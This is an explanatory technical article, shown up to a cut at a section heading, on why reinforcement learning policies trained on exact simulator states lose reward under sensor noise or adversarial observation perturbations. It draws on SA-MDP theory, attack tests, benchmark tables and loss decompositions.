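# Reinforcement learning agents trained on true states and deployed on perturbed observations

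## What is the mismatch between training on true states and acting on perturbed observations?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Much of this learning happens in simulators, where a robot can fall over a million times without being damaged. A simulator can also give the agent the exact state of the world at every step, which no sensor can do. In deployment, the agent has to rely on sensors such as cameras, joint encoders or GPS receivers, which make errors and whose output an attacker may be able to tamper with. The agent learned its behaviour from exact information but now acts on information that is slightly wrong, and its reward can drop sharply even when the errors are tiny.

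### A pole on a cart

In the inverted pendulum, a standard benchmark task, an agent pushes a cart left or right along a rail to try to keep a pole hinged to its top upright. The true state s consists of four numbers: the cart's position, the pole's angle, and the speed at which each is changing. The action a is the push. The system then moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a reward R(s, a, s′), which here is one point for every step the pole stays up.

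These ingredients and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less, make up a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. An agent that sees the true state therefore doesn't need to remember the past to act optimally.

A policy π is the agent's rule for acting, where π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. The return is the total reward of an episode, usually discounted so that a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s, whether or not the policy would choose it, and follows the policy afterward. When the pole is tipping to the right, comparing the Q-values of the two actions shows whether pushing right or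 left has the higher expected return.

Some algorithms, such as the deep Q-network (DQN), learn only a Q-function, represented by a neural network, and take the action with the highest score. Others, such as PPO and DDPG, train a separate policy network and use a learned estimate of V or Q, called the critic, to evaluate actions. This critic is used only during training, so it may use information that the deployed policy will never have.

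The value function satisfies a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) · (R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′))

The value of a state is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the actions the policy might take and the states that might follow. In the equation, the policy's input is s. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening of an introductory course, explains that this is often a loose convention, because the agent actually receives an observation and the correct symbol would be o. The convention is harmless as long as the observation and the state are the same.

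### When the observation is wrong

Suppose the pole leans two degrees to the right, but the sensor reports that it leans one degree to the left. The policy pushes the cart left, which would correct the reported lean but worsens the real one, because the pole's motion depends on its real angle.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, formalized this situation as the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), which is now the standard model. It adds an adversary and a perturbation set to an MDP. The adversary ν is a rule that takes the true state s and returns the perturbed observation ν(s) that the agent sees. The perturbation set B(s) contains the observations the adversary may show when the true state is s. Without this limit, the adversary could show any observation, and the problem would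 become trivial. Worst-case sensor error also counts as an adversary under this definition.

In experiments, B(s) is usually a small box around the true state, in which each coordinate may be off by at most ε, the perturbation budget. For the pole, Zhang and colleagues divided each coordinate by its standard deviation in normal operation and set ε to 0.3, so each reading could be wrong by up to 0.3 standard deviations. For Atari video games, where the state is an image, they allowed each pixel to change by 1/255 of its range, which is one step of brightness.

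For a fixed policy and a fixed adversary, the value equation becomes:

Ṽ(s) = Σₐ π(a | ν(s)) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) · (R(s, a, s′) + γ Ṽ(s′))

One term has changed: π(a | s) is now π(a | ν(s)). The transition probabilities and the reward still take the true s. The Q-function changes in the same place, one step later, because its first action is given:

Q̃(s, a) = Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) · (R(s, a, s′) + γ Σₐ′ π(a′ | ν(s′)) Q̃(s′, a′))

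Here too, Q̃ takes true states as its argument, but the policy chooses its actions from perturbed ones. A critic can therefore score true states, but its values will be wrong if they are computed as though the policy also sees those states.

The same paper gives a three-state example. In each state the agent can stay or move to the next state in a circle. It earns 1 for moving from state 1 and 1 for staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. With γ = 0.99, the best policy on true states moves from state 1 and stays in states 2 and 3. It earns 1 on every step, so its return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 from any starting state. Suppose an adversary shows the agent state 2 when the true state is 1, and state 1 when the true state is 2 or 3. The same policy then picks the wrong action in every state, and its return is 0. A policy that chooses between the two actions by coin flip has an expected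 return of 50 with or without the adversary, because it ignores its input.

A policy that always stays also ignores its input. It earns 100 from states 2 and 3 and nothing from state 1, so whether it does better than the coin-flip policy depends on where the episode begins. Zhang and colleagues proved that an SA-MDP need not have any memoryless policy that is best from every starting state. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, returned to the same example and proved that allowing memory does not guarantee such a policy either. A best policy does exist for a given distribution of starting states, at least when states, actions and observations are finite in number, so any claim about "the best policy under attack" needs to specify that distribution.

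### Why memory can help

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an older model for agents that cannot see the true state. Each true state produces observations with fixed probabilities, and the agent has to act on those observations. This model fits ordinary sensor noise with a constant distribution, but Kaplowitz and colleagues explain that it does not fit an adversary, because the probabilities then depend on the adversary's strategy, which can change in response to the agent's.

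However, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) proved in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* that an SA-MDP with a fixed adversary is a POMDP. Its observation probabilities are the adversary's choices, ν(ŝ | s), where ŝ is the observation shown. The true states still follow the Markov rule, but the agent no longer sees them. The latest observation may lack information that earlier ones provide, so optimal policies in POMDPs typically depend on history.

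The pole cannot swing from one side to the other between two readings, so a report that contradicts the last several readings and pushes is suspect. Kaplowitz and colleagues give a clearer example. The adversary can swap the reports of states 1 and 2, which call for opposite actions, but it cannot disguise state 3, which always leads to state 1. An agent without memory has to guess which state it is in when it receives a report of state 1 or 2, but an agent that remembers just having seen state 3 can tell that it is in state 1, regardless of the report.

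Zhang and colleagues tested this mismatch in 2021 on a small grid with a target worth +1 and traps worth -1. An adversary could report any of the four neighbouring cells to the agent in place of the true one. The policy that is optimal on true states reached the target easily without interference, but it repeatedly walked into a trap when facing the adversary best suited to defeat it. The researchers then fixed that adversary's strategy and used SARSOP, a planning program for POMDPs, to solve the resulting problem. SARSOP produced a controller with eight internal memory states that earned close to the full reward.

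This is good evidence that the missing information could be recovered from history, but weaker evidence of robustness, because an adversary that could respond to the new controller might well find different perturbations that work against it. Exact planning of this sort is also feasible only for problems far smaller than those to which deep reinforcement learning is usually applied.

### What the adversary leaves alone

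"Robust reinforcement learning" covers several problems that are easy to confuse with this one. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) separates them by splitting a time step into the four moments at which agent and environment exchange information. An attack on the state, such as a shove to the real pole, changes the observation, the reward and the next state. An attack on the observation affects the environment only through the action the agent picks in response. An attack on the action makes the motor push differently from the agent's command, even though the agent decided correctly. An attack on the reward changes only the score the agent receives.

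The vocabulary is a trap here, because many papers on perturbed observations call them "state perturbations" even though the state stays as it was.

Changed physics is a separate problem, which a robust MDP models by letting the agent see the true state while the transition probabilities may be the least favourable in some set. This covers cases such as a pole that is heavier or longer than the simulated one. Robustness to such changes doesn't guarantee robustness to a misread angle, or vice versa. Poisoned rewards do harm during training. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues note in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) that the reward function has no direct effect on how a finished policy performs. Real deployments can suffer from several of these problems at once, and the benchmark suite *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) lets users combine disturbances to observations,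 actions and the environment.

Of the four attacks, the one on observations makes an optimal defence hardest to compute. McMahan and colleagues showed that finding even an approximately optimal defence against it is NP-hard in general, meaning that no efficient method is known. They could compute optimal memoryless defences efficiently when observation attacks were excluded.

### Four places where a state enters training

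Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, criticised existing defences for choosing actions with a value or policy network trained on true states, although the agent sees only perturbed states at test time. They attributed unstable performance to this mismatch.

Judging the complaint requires some care with the phrase "trained on true states", because a state enters training in four places.

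1. **Choosing actions while collecting data.** The policy needs an input before it can pick a push. If that input is the true state, the agent never lives through the consequences of its own misreadings, such as a pole already falling the wrong way.
2. **The policy's loss.** Each update makes some action more or less likely for a given input, and that input can be the true state or the perturbed one.
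3. **The critic's input and target.** The critic learns to match a target, typically the reward plus γ times the estimated value of what comes next. Two choices hide in this: which state the critic scores, and which input the policy uses to pick the next action.
4. **The replay buffer.** Many algorithms store past transitions and learn from random batches of them, as Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out in their survey. Whatever form of the state goes into the store comes out again in later updates.

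In DQN, one network is both policy and critic, so the second and third places are the same. PPO stores a fresh batch of experience for each round of updates instead of keeping a long-lived buffer.

Training methods can differ in where they use true and perturbed states. Zhang and colleagues' 2020 methods, SA-DQN, SA-PPO and SA-DDPG, use true states throughout, and use perturbed states only in a penalty on how much the network's output changes. Their 2021 method, ATLA, trains the agent in alternation with a learned adversary and uses perturbed states everywhere. Sun and Zheng's pessimistic Q-learning, which picks the action that is best in the worst possible true state, uses both.

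| Method | Choosing actions | Policy's loss | Critic or Q-function | Stored data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training in a simulator | true | true | true | true |
| SA-DQN, SA-PPO, SA-DDPG | true | true, plus a penalty that uses perturbed states | true | true |
| ATLA | perturbed | perturbed | perturbed | perturbed |
| Pessimistic Q-learning (basic version) | perturbed | no separate policy | scores true states; next action comes from a perturbed one | none |

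*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes an early mixed approach by Behzadan and Munir, which periodically adds perturbed states to DQN's replay buffer, picking those that maximise the error in the network's value estimates. Sun and Zheng's version for Atari games runs the true images through the same cleaning model that the deployed agent will apply to perturbed ones, and stores the cleaned images.

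The complaint therefore describes SA-DQN well, apart from the penalty, but it does not describe ATLA, which Sun and Zheng's introduction also lists among the methods at fault. Later in the paper they make the charge more narrowly, against SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN, a related method that adds an estimate of worst-case reward to the training objective. Their own basic algorithm still feeds true states to its Q-function, but it removes the inconsistency in how the agent chooses its actions.

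## How much reward does a clean-trained policy lose?

On the pole-and-cart task, a clean-trained policy can lose almost all of its reward. In 2020 Zhang and colleagues trained a DDPG agent that kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps of every test episode. With an adversary perturbing its readings within the 0.3 budget, the pole fell after an average of 92 steps. Their DQN agent for the video game Pong won every game 21–0 but lost every game 0–21 once an adversary could change each pixel by 1/255 of its range. In Freeway, another Atari game, the same change reduced the score from 34 to 0.

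An adversary chose those perturbations to hurt performance. Random errors of the same size usually reduce reward much less, so a figure for lost reward means little unless the test that produced it is also described.

### How the tests work

Researchers test a trained policy by freezing it, replacing each true state with an observation from the perturbation set B(s), and recording the return. The simplest test draws each coordinate's error uniformly at random between −ε and ε. This noise resembles ordinary sensor error and does not depend on the policy.

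The maximal action difference test (MAD), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in the same paper, searches B(s) for the observation that changes the agent's action most. Many policies for continuous control draw their action from a bell curve with mean μ(s) and a covariance matrix Σ that is the same in every state. For these policies, the test looks for the ŝ in B(s) that maximises

(μ(s) − μ(ŝ))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(s) − μ(ŝ))

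This is the squared distance between the two average actions, scaled by the policy's randomness. A large change in action isn't always harmful, though. If the pole leans right, pushing right too hard may do less damage than pushing gently left.

A critic can steer the search towards harm. Starting from the true state, the test takes repeated small steps of size η that lower the estimated value of the agent's response:

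ŝ ← proj( ŝ − η ∇Q(s, π(ŝ)) )

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to ŝ, and proj moves the result back into B(s) if it falls outside. This method is projected gradient descent (PGD). The first argument of Q stays at the true s because the action is taken in that state. An earlier version of the test used the perturbed state in both arguments of Q, and Zhang and colleagues found it less effective.

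The test's strength depends on the quality of its critic. PPO's critic scores states, not actions, so testers often minimise V(ŝ) instead. This finds the observation the critic values least, which may not lead the policy to take the worst action. Zhang and colleagues' Robust Sarsa test avoids relying on the training critic by learning a new Q-function for the frozen policy. A penalty keeps the Q-function's estimates from jumping when the action changes slightly, since such jumps would send the search in useless directions.

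The strongest of the common tests trains the adversary by reinforcement learning. The frozen policy is part of the adversary's environment. The adversary sees the true state, its action is the perturbation, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign flipped. This is an ordinary MDP, so an optimal adversary exists and a standard algorithm such as PPO can search for it. The adversary can also plan ahead, choosing a perturbation that does no immediate harm but leads to a fall later. It needs to run the policy, but it doesn't need the policy's weights or gradients.

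Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran all of these tests on one PPO agent for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The agent earned a reward of 7117 without perturbation, 5486 under uniform noise and 5761 under the critic-based test, so the critic-based test did less damage than random noise. MAD reduced the reward to 1836. Robust Sarsa reduced it to 489, and the agent almost stopped moving. Under the learned adversary, the agent ran backwards and earned −660.

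The critic-based test alone would have given a loss of 19 percent. The true worst case is the lowest return that any allowed adversary can cause, so a test can overestimate that return but never underestimate it. If the search fails to find a strong adversary, the policy appears robust even when it isn't. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 adversaries with different settings against each agent and reported the lowest return.

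### Results for undefended agents

Nakanishi and colleagues ran similarly demanding tests in 2025. For each agent, they made about seventy training runs of PPO-based adversaries and several more with soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from a replay buffer and gives the policy a bonus for keeping its actions random. The adversaries included PA-AD, a two-part design in which a learned component picks the direction in which to push the agent's action and a gradient search finds a perturbation that pushes it that way.

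The agents below had no defence against perturbed observations. All four tasks reward a simulated body for moving forward. Hopper has one leg, HalfCheetah and Walker2d have two, and Ant has four.

| Task | Budget ε | Algorithm | No perturbation | Uniform noise | Lowest across all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | PPO | 3018 | 3122 | 871 |
| Hopper | 0.075 | SAC | 3199 | 3213 | 2979 |
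| Walker2d | 0.05 | PPO | 3895 | 3953 | 540 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | SAC | 5866 | 5601 | 337 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | PPO | 5917 | 5674 | −128 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | SAC | 10985 | 6411 | −51 |
| Ant | 0.15 | PPO | 5628 | 5586 | −404 |
| Ant | 0.15 | SAC | 6583 | 996 | −1953 |

PPO lost at most 4 percent of its reward to uniform noise on any task, but at least 71 percent in the worst case. Passing a random-noise test is therefore almost no evidence of robustness to an attacker. SAC on Ant, by contrast, lost 85 percent of its reward to random errors alone, so a noisy sensor would be enough to ruin its performance even without an attacker.

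Reward on true states predicts neither kind of loss well. On HalfCheetah, SAC earned nearly twice as much as PPO without perturbation but only 13 percent more under uniform noise, and both fell to near zero in the worst case. On Ant, SAC earned more than PPO without perturbation but far less under perturbation.

Some of the spread comes from differences between the tests. The budget applies to every coordinate and is three times as large for Ant as for Walker2d. A typical uniform perturbation is about six times as long on Ant as on Hopper in Euclidean distance, partly because Ant's state has 111 coordinates and Hopper's has 11. But PPO faced the same noise on Ant and lost less than 1 percent of its reward, so perturbation size can't be the whole explanation.

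The choice of SAC does not explain its good result on Hopper either. Nakanishi and colleagues suggest that SAC's bonus for random actions makes it naturally robust to small perturbations, but with the same bonus its worst result on Walker2d was 337, even though the perturbation budget was smaller. The Hopper result may be partly due to a higher target for randomness than the usual rule gives, which they set because training was unstable without it.

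The table gives the total loss, which includes any reward that even an ideal agent would lose because the perturbed observations carry less information. This unavoidable part must be small for SAC on Ant under uniform noise, since one of the agents that Nakanishi and colleagues trained with a defence still earned 6552.

### How far to trust a single number

Reinforcement learning runs with identical settings give different results because training depends on random numbers. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents for each method in 2021 and reported the one with median robustness. Nakanishi and colleagues trained eight, took the median agent, and ran 20 episodes per test. The standard deviations in both papers measure how one agent's episodes vary, so they don't show how much a newly trained agent might differ.

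Even a single agent's reward can vary widely between episodes. Against one type of adversary, SAC on Walker2d averaged 2143 with a standard deviation of 2452, which suggests that some episodes went fairly well while others ended in an early fall. On Hopper, the standard deviation under the same type of adversary was 1.

The loss also depends on the adversary. PPO on Walker2d earned 1961 against the best PPO-trained adversary of the basic design, but only 540 against one trained with SAC. Results also vary between papers. Without perturbation, PPO on HalfCheetah earned 7117 in a 2021 paper and 5917 in a 2025 paper. Comparisons are safest between agents that the same researchers trained and tested.

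Shared software is meant to reduce these differences. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) presented a library that runs the same attacks and defences on any compatible agent. It tested DQN, PPO and SAC on lunar landing and highway driving, at five budgets from 0 to 0.05. The main score is the area under the curve of return against ε, divided by its value without attack, so 1 means no loss.

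Without a defence, SAC on the landing task scored 0.590 under PGD. DQN scored 0.848 under PGD and 0.793 under a one-step gradient attack. The two algorithms faced different threats because the library limits the largest change to any coordinate for agents with discrete actions (DQN), but limits the overall length of the perturbation for agents with continuous actions (SAC).

On the highway task, every undefended score lay between 0.969 and 1.004. This is weak evidence of safety because the benchmark includes only gradient-based attacks and no learned adversary. PPO scored exactly 1.000 there under every attack and every defence, as it would if it took the same actions regardless of its input. The benchmark's 115,200 episodes also came from only six trained agents, one for each pairing of algorithm and task. Each setting used three random seeds and 40 episodes per seed at each budget.

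The Robust Gymnasium suite covers more everyday errors. Its *Observation Disruptor* documentation page describes a module that alters the observation at set intervals, using the user's choice of Gaussian noise, uniform noise or a constant shift like that of a badly calibrated sensor. In the example code, both noise options draw one random number and add it to every coordinate, whereas the uniform noise in the table above gives each coordinate its own error.

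The module can also prompt a language model to revise the observation slightly whenever the reward has risen. The resulting disturbances vary, but the language model is not trained to find the worst one, so the result is weak evidence about the worst case.

### Lower bounds that no attack can break

Testing can show that a policy is fragile, but it cannot rule out a stronger attack that nobody has tried. A certificate is a proof that the return will not fall below some value. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* shows how current methods produce such certificates.

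The method first adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before the policy sees it. An adversary who shifts an observation then only moves the centre of a bell curve, and the old and new curves overlap. The total variation distance, which is the largest difference in probability that the two curves can give to any event, is at most

2Φ(ε / 2σ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If ε equals σ, this comes to about 0.38. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 100 and that the noisy policy averages 90 without an attack. The adversary can then lower the average by at most 38 points, to 52. The full method solves an optimisation problem to find the bound, estimates the necessary averages from sampled episodes, and subtracts a margin so that the bound holds with at least 99 percent confidence.

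The guarantee applies to the policy with added noise, not to the original policy. Its perturbation budget covers the whole episode, whereas the adversaries in the table could use their full budget at every step. The derivation also assumes that the adversary perturbs only the first observation. A certified bound at ε = 0.15 therefore does not show how the same agent would perform in the tests of Nakanishi and colleagues.

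### When noise raises the score

Perturbations sometimes raise a policy's score. In the landing task of Mohan and colleagues, PPO scored between 1.28 and 1.47 under attack, well above its clean level. They explain that this agent had learned the task badly and that small perturbations sometimes pushed it into better behaviour.

Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, found a similar effect in a language model. Their task was a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts that block one another in ways the solver has to discover. In a physical version, OpenAI's o1 model chose the moves and a robot arm carried them out. The model solved 80 percent of trials whether it received camera images or an exact description of every part. It reached that level after 11 moves with colour images and 15 with the exact description.

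To test whether errors were helping, Zenkri and Brock simulated the puzzle and gave an older model, GPT-4o, false reports of its last move's outcome with a fixed probability. The model solved 23.3 percent of trials with accurate reports and about 2.85 times as many when 40 percent of the reports were false. At higher error rates, it solved fewer. The model tended to repeat the same sequence of moves until it ran out of time, but did so less often with false reports. Each error rate had only 30 trials, so the exact rate at which the model did best is uncertain.

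This result isn't evidence for or against training on true states, because GPT-4o was given only a written prompt and wasn't trained on exact or noisy lockbox states. The false reports helped by interrupting its habit of repeating failed sequences, which a direct instruction not to repeat them might also have done.

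## Why does a policy trained on true states fail?

Any policy would lose some reward under perturbation, because a perturbed observation can carry less information than the true state. A policy trained on true states usually loses more. Its neural network may react sharply to tiny changes in its input, its plan may leave no room for error, and its value estimates are based on every later observation being correct. A small mistake can then grow through the environment's dynamics.

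### Dividing the loss in two

Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π that sees true states, and J_ν(π) its expected return when the adversary or noise ν perturbs what it sees. Let π_clean be the clean-trained policy and π_best the policy with the highest return in the perturbed setting. The total loss then splits as follows:

J(π_clean) − J_ν(π_clean) = [J(π_clean) − J_ν(π_best)] + [J_ν(π_best) − J_ν(π_clean)]

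The first bracket is the unavoidable loss and the second is the mismatch loss. If the adversary adapts to the policy it faces, J_ν(π) is the return of π against the adversary that is worst for π.

The unavoidable loss can't be negative when π_clean is optimal on true states, because an agent that sees the true states could always imitate one that doesn't. If π_clean is badly trained, the loss can be negative, which is how an agent's score can rise under attack.

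Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives*. Their agent learns from true states, encounters noisy observations only once deployed, and has no advance information about the noise. They call the total loss caused by the noise the policy's robustness regret.

In an example with invented numbers, a robot has to cross a river by a narrow bridge or a wide one. With true states, the narrow bridge is quicker and returns 10, while the wide bridge returns 6. With perturbed observations, the robot crosses the narrow bridge 60 percent of the time and otherwise falls in, for a return of −10. The narrow bridge's average return is then 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. The wide bridge still returns 6 because small position errors do no harm there.

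A robot trained on true states takes the narrow bridge, and its return drops from 10 to 2 when its observations are perturbed. The best policy for the perturbed setting takes the wide bridge and earns 6. The total loss of 8 therefore consists of an unavoidable loss of 10 − 6 = 4 and a mismatch loss of 6 − 2 = 4.

Both parts of the loss depend on whether the policy has memory. Suppose the errors in successive readings are independent, and a robot that compares several readings can cross the narrow bridge 90 percent of the time. The best policy now averages 8, so the unavoidable loss shrinks to 2. The clean-trained robot behaves as before and still loses 8 in total, so the mismatch loss grows to 6.

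A small total loss is not a good goal on its own. A robot that takes the wide bridge whatever it observes loses nothing to perturbation, and Jarne Ornia and colleagues proved that the same is true of every policy that ignores its input. Many such policies earn very little, so the researchers look for robustness only among policies whose return on true states is within a chosen tolerance of the best. In the bridge example, a tolerance below 4 would rule out the wide bridge, even though it is the better choice under perturbation.

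The mismatch loss is also only an upper limit on what a different training method could recover, since training may not find the best policy. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) studies a control problem simple enough to solve exactly, in which the agent sees only part of the state during both training and use. The agent's best possible policy has a control cost 10.4 percent higher than that of an ideal controller that sees everything. A standard actor-critic algorithm, which trains a policy with the help of a critic, settles on a policy 35 percent worse than the agent's best, because of a bias in what the critic learns. Giving the agent a memory of past observations did not help, but changing how far ahead it looks did. Since this problem has no mismatch between training and use, the 35 percent is a separate loss that can also occur when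 training and use match.

### Networks that react sharply to small changes

The DQN agent described earlier went from winning every game of Pong to losing every game when an adversary changed each pixel of the screen by one step of brightness. The ball and paddles were still plainly visible, so almost all of this drop must be mismatch loss, and the network is the most likely cause.

In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turned this intuition into a general argument. They consider an adversary that can show the agent only states with the same best action as the true state. The policy that is optimal on true states then always takes the right action, so the unavoidable loss is zero. They argue that real adversaries nearly always meet this restriction when the perturbation budget ε is small. With a continuous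 state, exceptions can arise only within distance ε of a state where two actions tie for best or where the optimal Q-function is discontinuous.

If the optimal policy is already robust, the failure must come from errors in how training approximates it. DQN minimizes an average error over the states it visits, and that average can be small even when the error is large in narrow regions. Suppose a Q-function is almost perfect except in very thin slices of the state space, where it ranks the wrong action first. The slices take up so little space that the average error is tiny, and an agent that sees true states rarely lands in one. But if the slices are close enough together, every state has one within distance ε, so an adversary can always show the agent a state inside a slice.

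Li and colleagues constructed an MDP and proved that, for any positive bound on the average error, some Q-function meets the bound but still leaves a harmful observation within reach of almost every state. If the error is small at every state, not just on average, the agent is vulnerable only in a band about 2ε wide around the point where the best action changes.

The theorem shows that such Q-functions exist but doesn't show that DQN learns them. The experiments give the theorem some support. Li and colleagues trained an agent on an approximation of the largest error. Across four Atari games and five random seeds, it earned almost the same reward with and without a ten-step gradient attack. The unavoidable loss of reward under that kind of attack must therefore be small in those games.

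The claim that exceptions are rare is weaker for physical control. They may fill only a small volume of the state space, but an agent may spend most of its time there. A well-balanced pole, for example, stays close to upright, where the best push switches from left to right. One wrong push there does little harm, because the two actions have nearly equal value. But those values hold only if the agent reads the next state correctly, and an adversary can make it misread that state too.

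### Failure without a network

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues used a small grid world with no neural network. The agent's policy and values are tables with one entry per cell, so they contain no approximation error. Reaching the target ends the game. Entering a trap carries a penalty of 1 but doesn't end it. The researchers computed the optimal policy for true states by policy iteration, an exact method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.

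They then held that policy fixed and solved for the adversary's policy. The adversary reports a neighbouring cell, and the agent makes the move its policy gives for that cell, which leads from its real position into a trap. Since a trap doesn't end the game, the adversary can repeat this forever.

The paper gives the agent's reward as minus infinity, which has to be an undiscounted total. Both sides used a discount factor of 0.9, so even an agent that entered a trap on every step would have a discounted return of −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10.

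The best move can differ between neighbouring cells in this grid, so the adversary is not the harmless kind that Li and colleagues consider. Even a perfect table of values does not protect the policy against it. If the policy is allowed memory, almost all of the loss is still mismatch loss, because SARSOP's eight-state controller earned close to the full reward against the same adversary.

The controller chooses each move based on its internal state, then updates that state using the next report. This can work because a fixed adversary's false reports are still informative. If the planner has the adversary's rule, a report of one cell narrows the true position to the few neighbouring cells that the adversary would disguise as the reported one. The agent's earlier moves and reports narrow it further.

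The controller depends on the observation probabilities staying the same. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) presents algorithms that find the largest deviation in these probabilities that keeps a given policy's value above a chosen minimum. In one version of the problem, it is enough to consider deviations that depend on the controller's internal state and not on the whole history, which makes the calculation feasible. The algorithms handled problems with tens of thousands of states.

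Memory alone does little to help an agent trained on true states, because the agent gains little in training from using earlier observations. Zhang and colleagues trained PPO agents with an LSTM, a network that carries information from step to step, and attacked them in the same way as ordinary PPO agents. The table gives the lowest average reward across all attacks.

| Task | PPO without memory | PPO with LSTM |
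|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 784 |
| Walker2d | 1086 | 1259 |
| Ant | −872 | −513 |
| HalfCheetah | −660 | −886 |

The LSTM agents did slightly better on three tasks and worse on the fourth. All of them lost more than half of the reward they earned on unperturbed observations. Memory was useful only when the agents were also trained against an adversary.

### Plans that leave no margin

Crossing the narrow bridge is a good plan for a robot that can see exactly where it is. Training on true states tends to favour such plans, because a safety margin usually reduces reward and brings no benefit when observations have no errors.

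In safe reinforcement learning, an agent earns rewards but also incurs costs, for instance for driving too fast or too close to an obstacle, and it must keep its expected total cost at or below a limit κ. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* that if some policy could earn more reward by breaking this limit, the optimal policy within the limit has an expected total cost of exactly κ.

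The optimal policy's expected cost equals the limit κ, because any policy below the limit could be improved. Before each episode, the agent could flip a weighted coin and occasionally follow the more rewarding, unsafe policy instead. If the coin picked the unsafe policy rarely enough, the average reward would rise and the average cost would stay within the limit. Since the optimal policy is already at the limit, any perturbation that increases its expected cost, even slightly, pushes it over. The result concerns averages, so a single episode may well cost less than κ.

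An attack can therefore also be dangerous without lowering the reward. No policy within the limit earns more than the optimal one, so an adversary that makes the agent earn more than that must also make it unsafe. Liu and colleagues built an attack on this principle, which chooses the observation that leads to the highest estimated reward. A test that measures only reward, like most of those described above, would miss the damage or even show an improvement.

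They also bounded the extra expected cost of perturbing a single observation:

extra cost ≤ 2Lε · (p C + γC / (1 − γ))

Here L measures how sharply the policy's action probabilities change with its input, C is the largest cost of a single step, and p is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state on the next step. They conclude from p that a safe policy should keep its distance from unsafe states. This is sensible advice, but the bound gives it little support. With γ = 0.99, the term without p is 99C, while the term with p is at most C. Avoiding unsafe states can therefore lower the bound by at most about 1 percent, whereas halving L halves it.

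### Values that assume correct observations

In the bridge example, training on true states gives the narrow bridge a value of 10, which is correct only if the robot sees its true position all the way across. Every update of an ordinary Q-function relies on the same assumption, because it values the next state as if the agent will act there on a correct observation.

A three-state example from Zhang and colleagues (2020) shows how misleading such Q-values can be. On true states, the optimal return is 100 from every state. If the agent wrongly stays in state 1, it earns nothing on that step, so that action's Q-value is 0 + 0.99 × 100 = 99, compared with 100 for the correct action. The wrong actions in states 2 and 3 also have a value of 99. These values suggest that a misreading lowers the return by only 1%, but an agent that misreads every state gets a return of 0.

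Jarne Ornia and colleagues call this one-step cost the noise disadvantage. It is the value of state s minus the expected Q-value of the action that the policy takes when it misreads s:

D(s) = V(s) − E[Q(s, a)], where a is the action chosen from the perturbed observation

A policy provably loses nothing overall if D is zero in every state. When D isn't zero, the standard performance difference lemma gives the total loss as the discounted sum of D over the states that the perturbed agent visits. In the three-state example, D is 1 on every step, so the sum is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, which is the entire return. A Q-function learned on true states can therefore be exactly right about the loss from each single mistake and still not show how much the agent loses when the mistakes continue.

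Even with the correct values for the perturbed setting, it may not be clear which policy to prefer. The table compares several memoryless policies for the three-state example, each against its worst-case adversary, which can show the agent any of the three states at any time.

| Policy | Return from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal on true states | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
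| Stay or move by coin flip | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The policy that is optimal on true states performs worst of those in the table, and it is the only one that uses its input. A random choice weighted towards staying does better than an even coin flip from every starting state.

No memoryless policy is best from every state, as the last row shows. Such a policy would have to match the return of 100 from states 2 and 3, which requires staying there on every step. Since the adversary can make those states look like any other, the policy would have to stay whatever it observes. Starting from state 1, it would then never leave and would earn 0, while the coin-flip policy earns 50.

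The size of the unavoidable loss therefore depends on where episodes begin. From states 2 and 3, always staying earns the full 100, so the unavoidable loss is zero and the clean-trained policy's whole loss is mismatch loss. From state 1, at least 61 of the 100 points are mismatch loss, because a weighted random choice would have earned that much. If all three starting states are equally likely, always staying averages 66.7, compared with 63.3 for the weighted choice.

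This example is extreme because the adversary can make any state look like any other. Zhang and colleagues also proved that, with a small budget, the damage is limited by how much the policy's action can change within the perturbation set.

### Errors that grow through the dynamics

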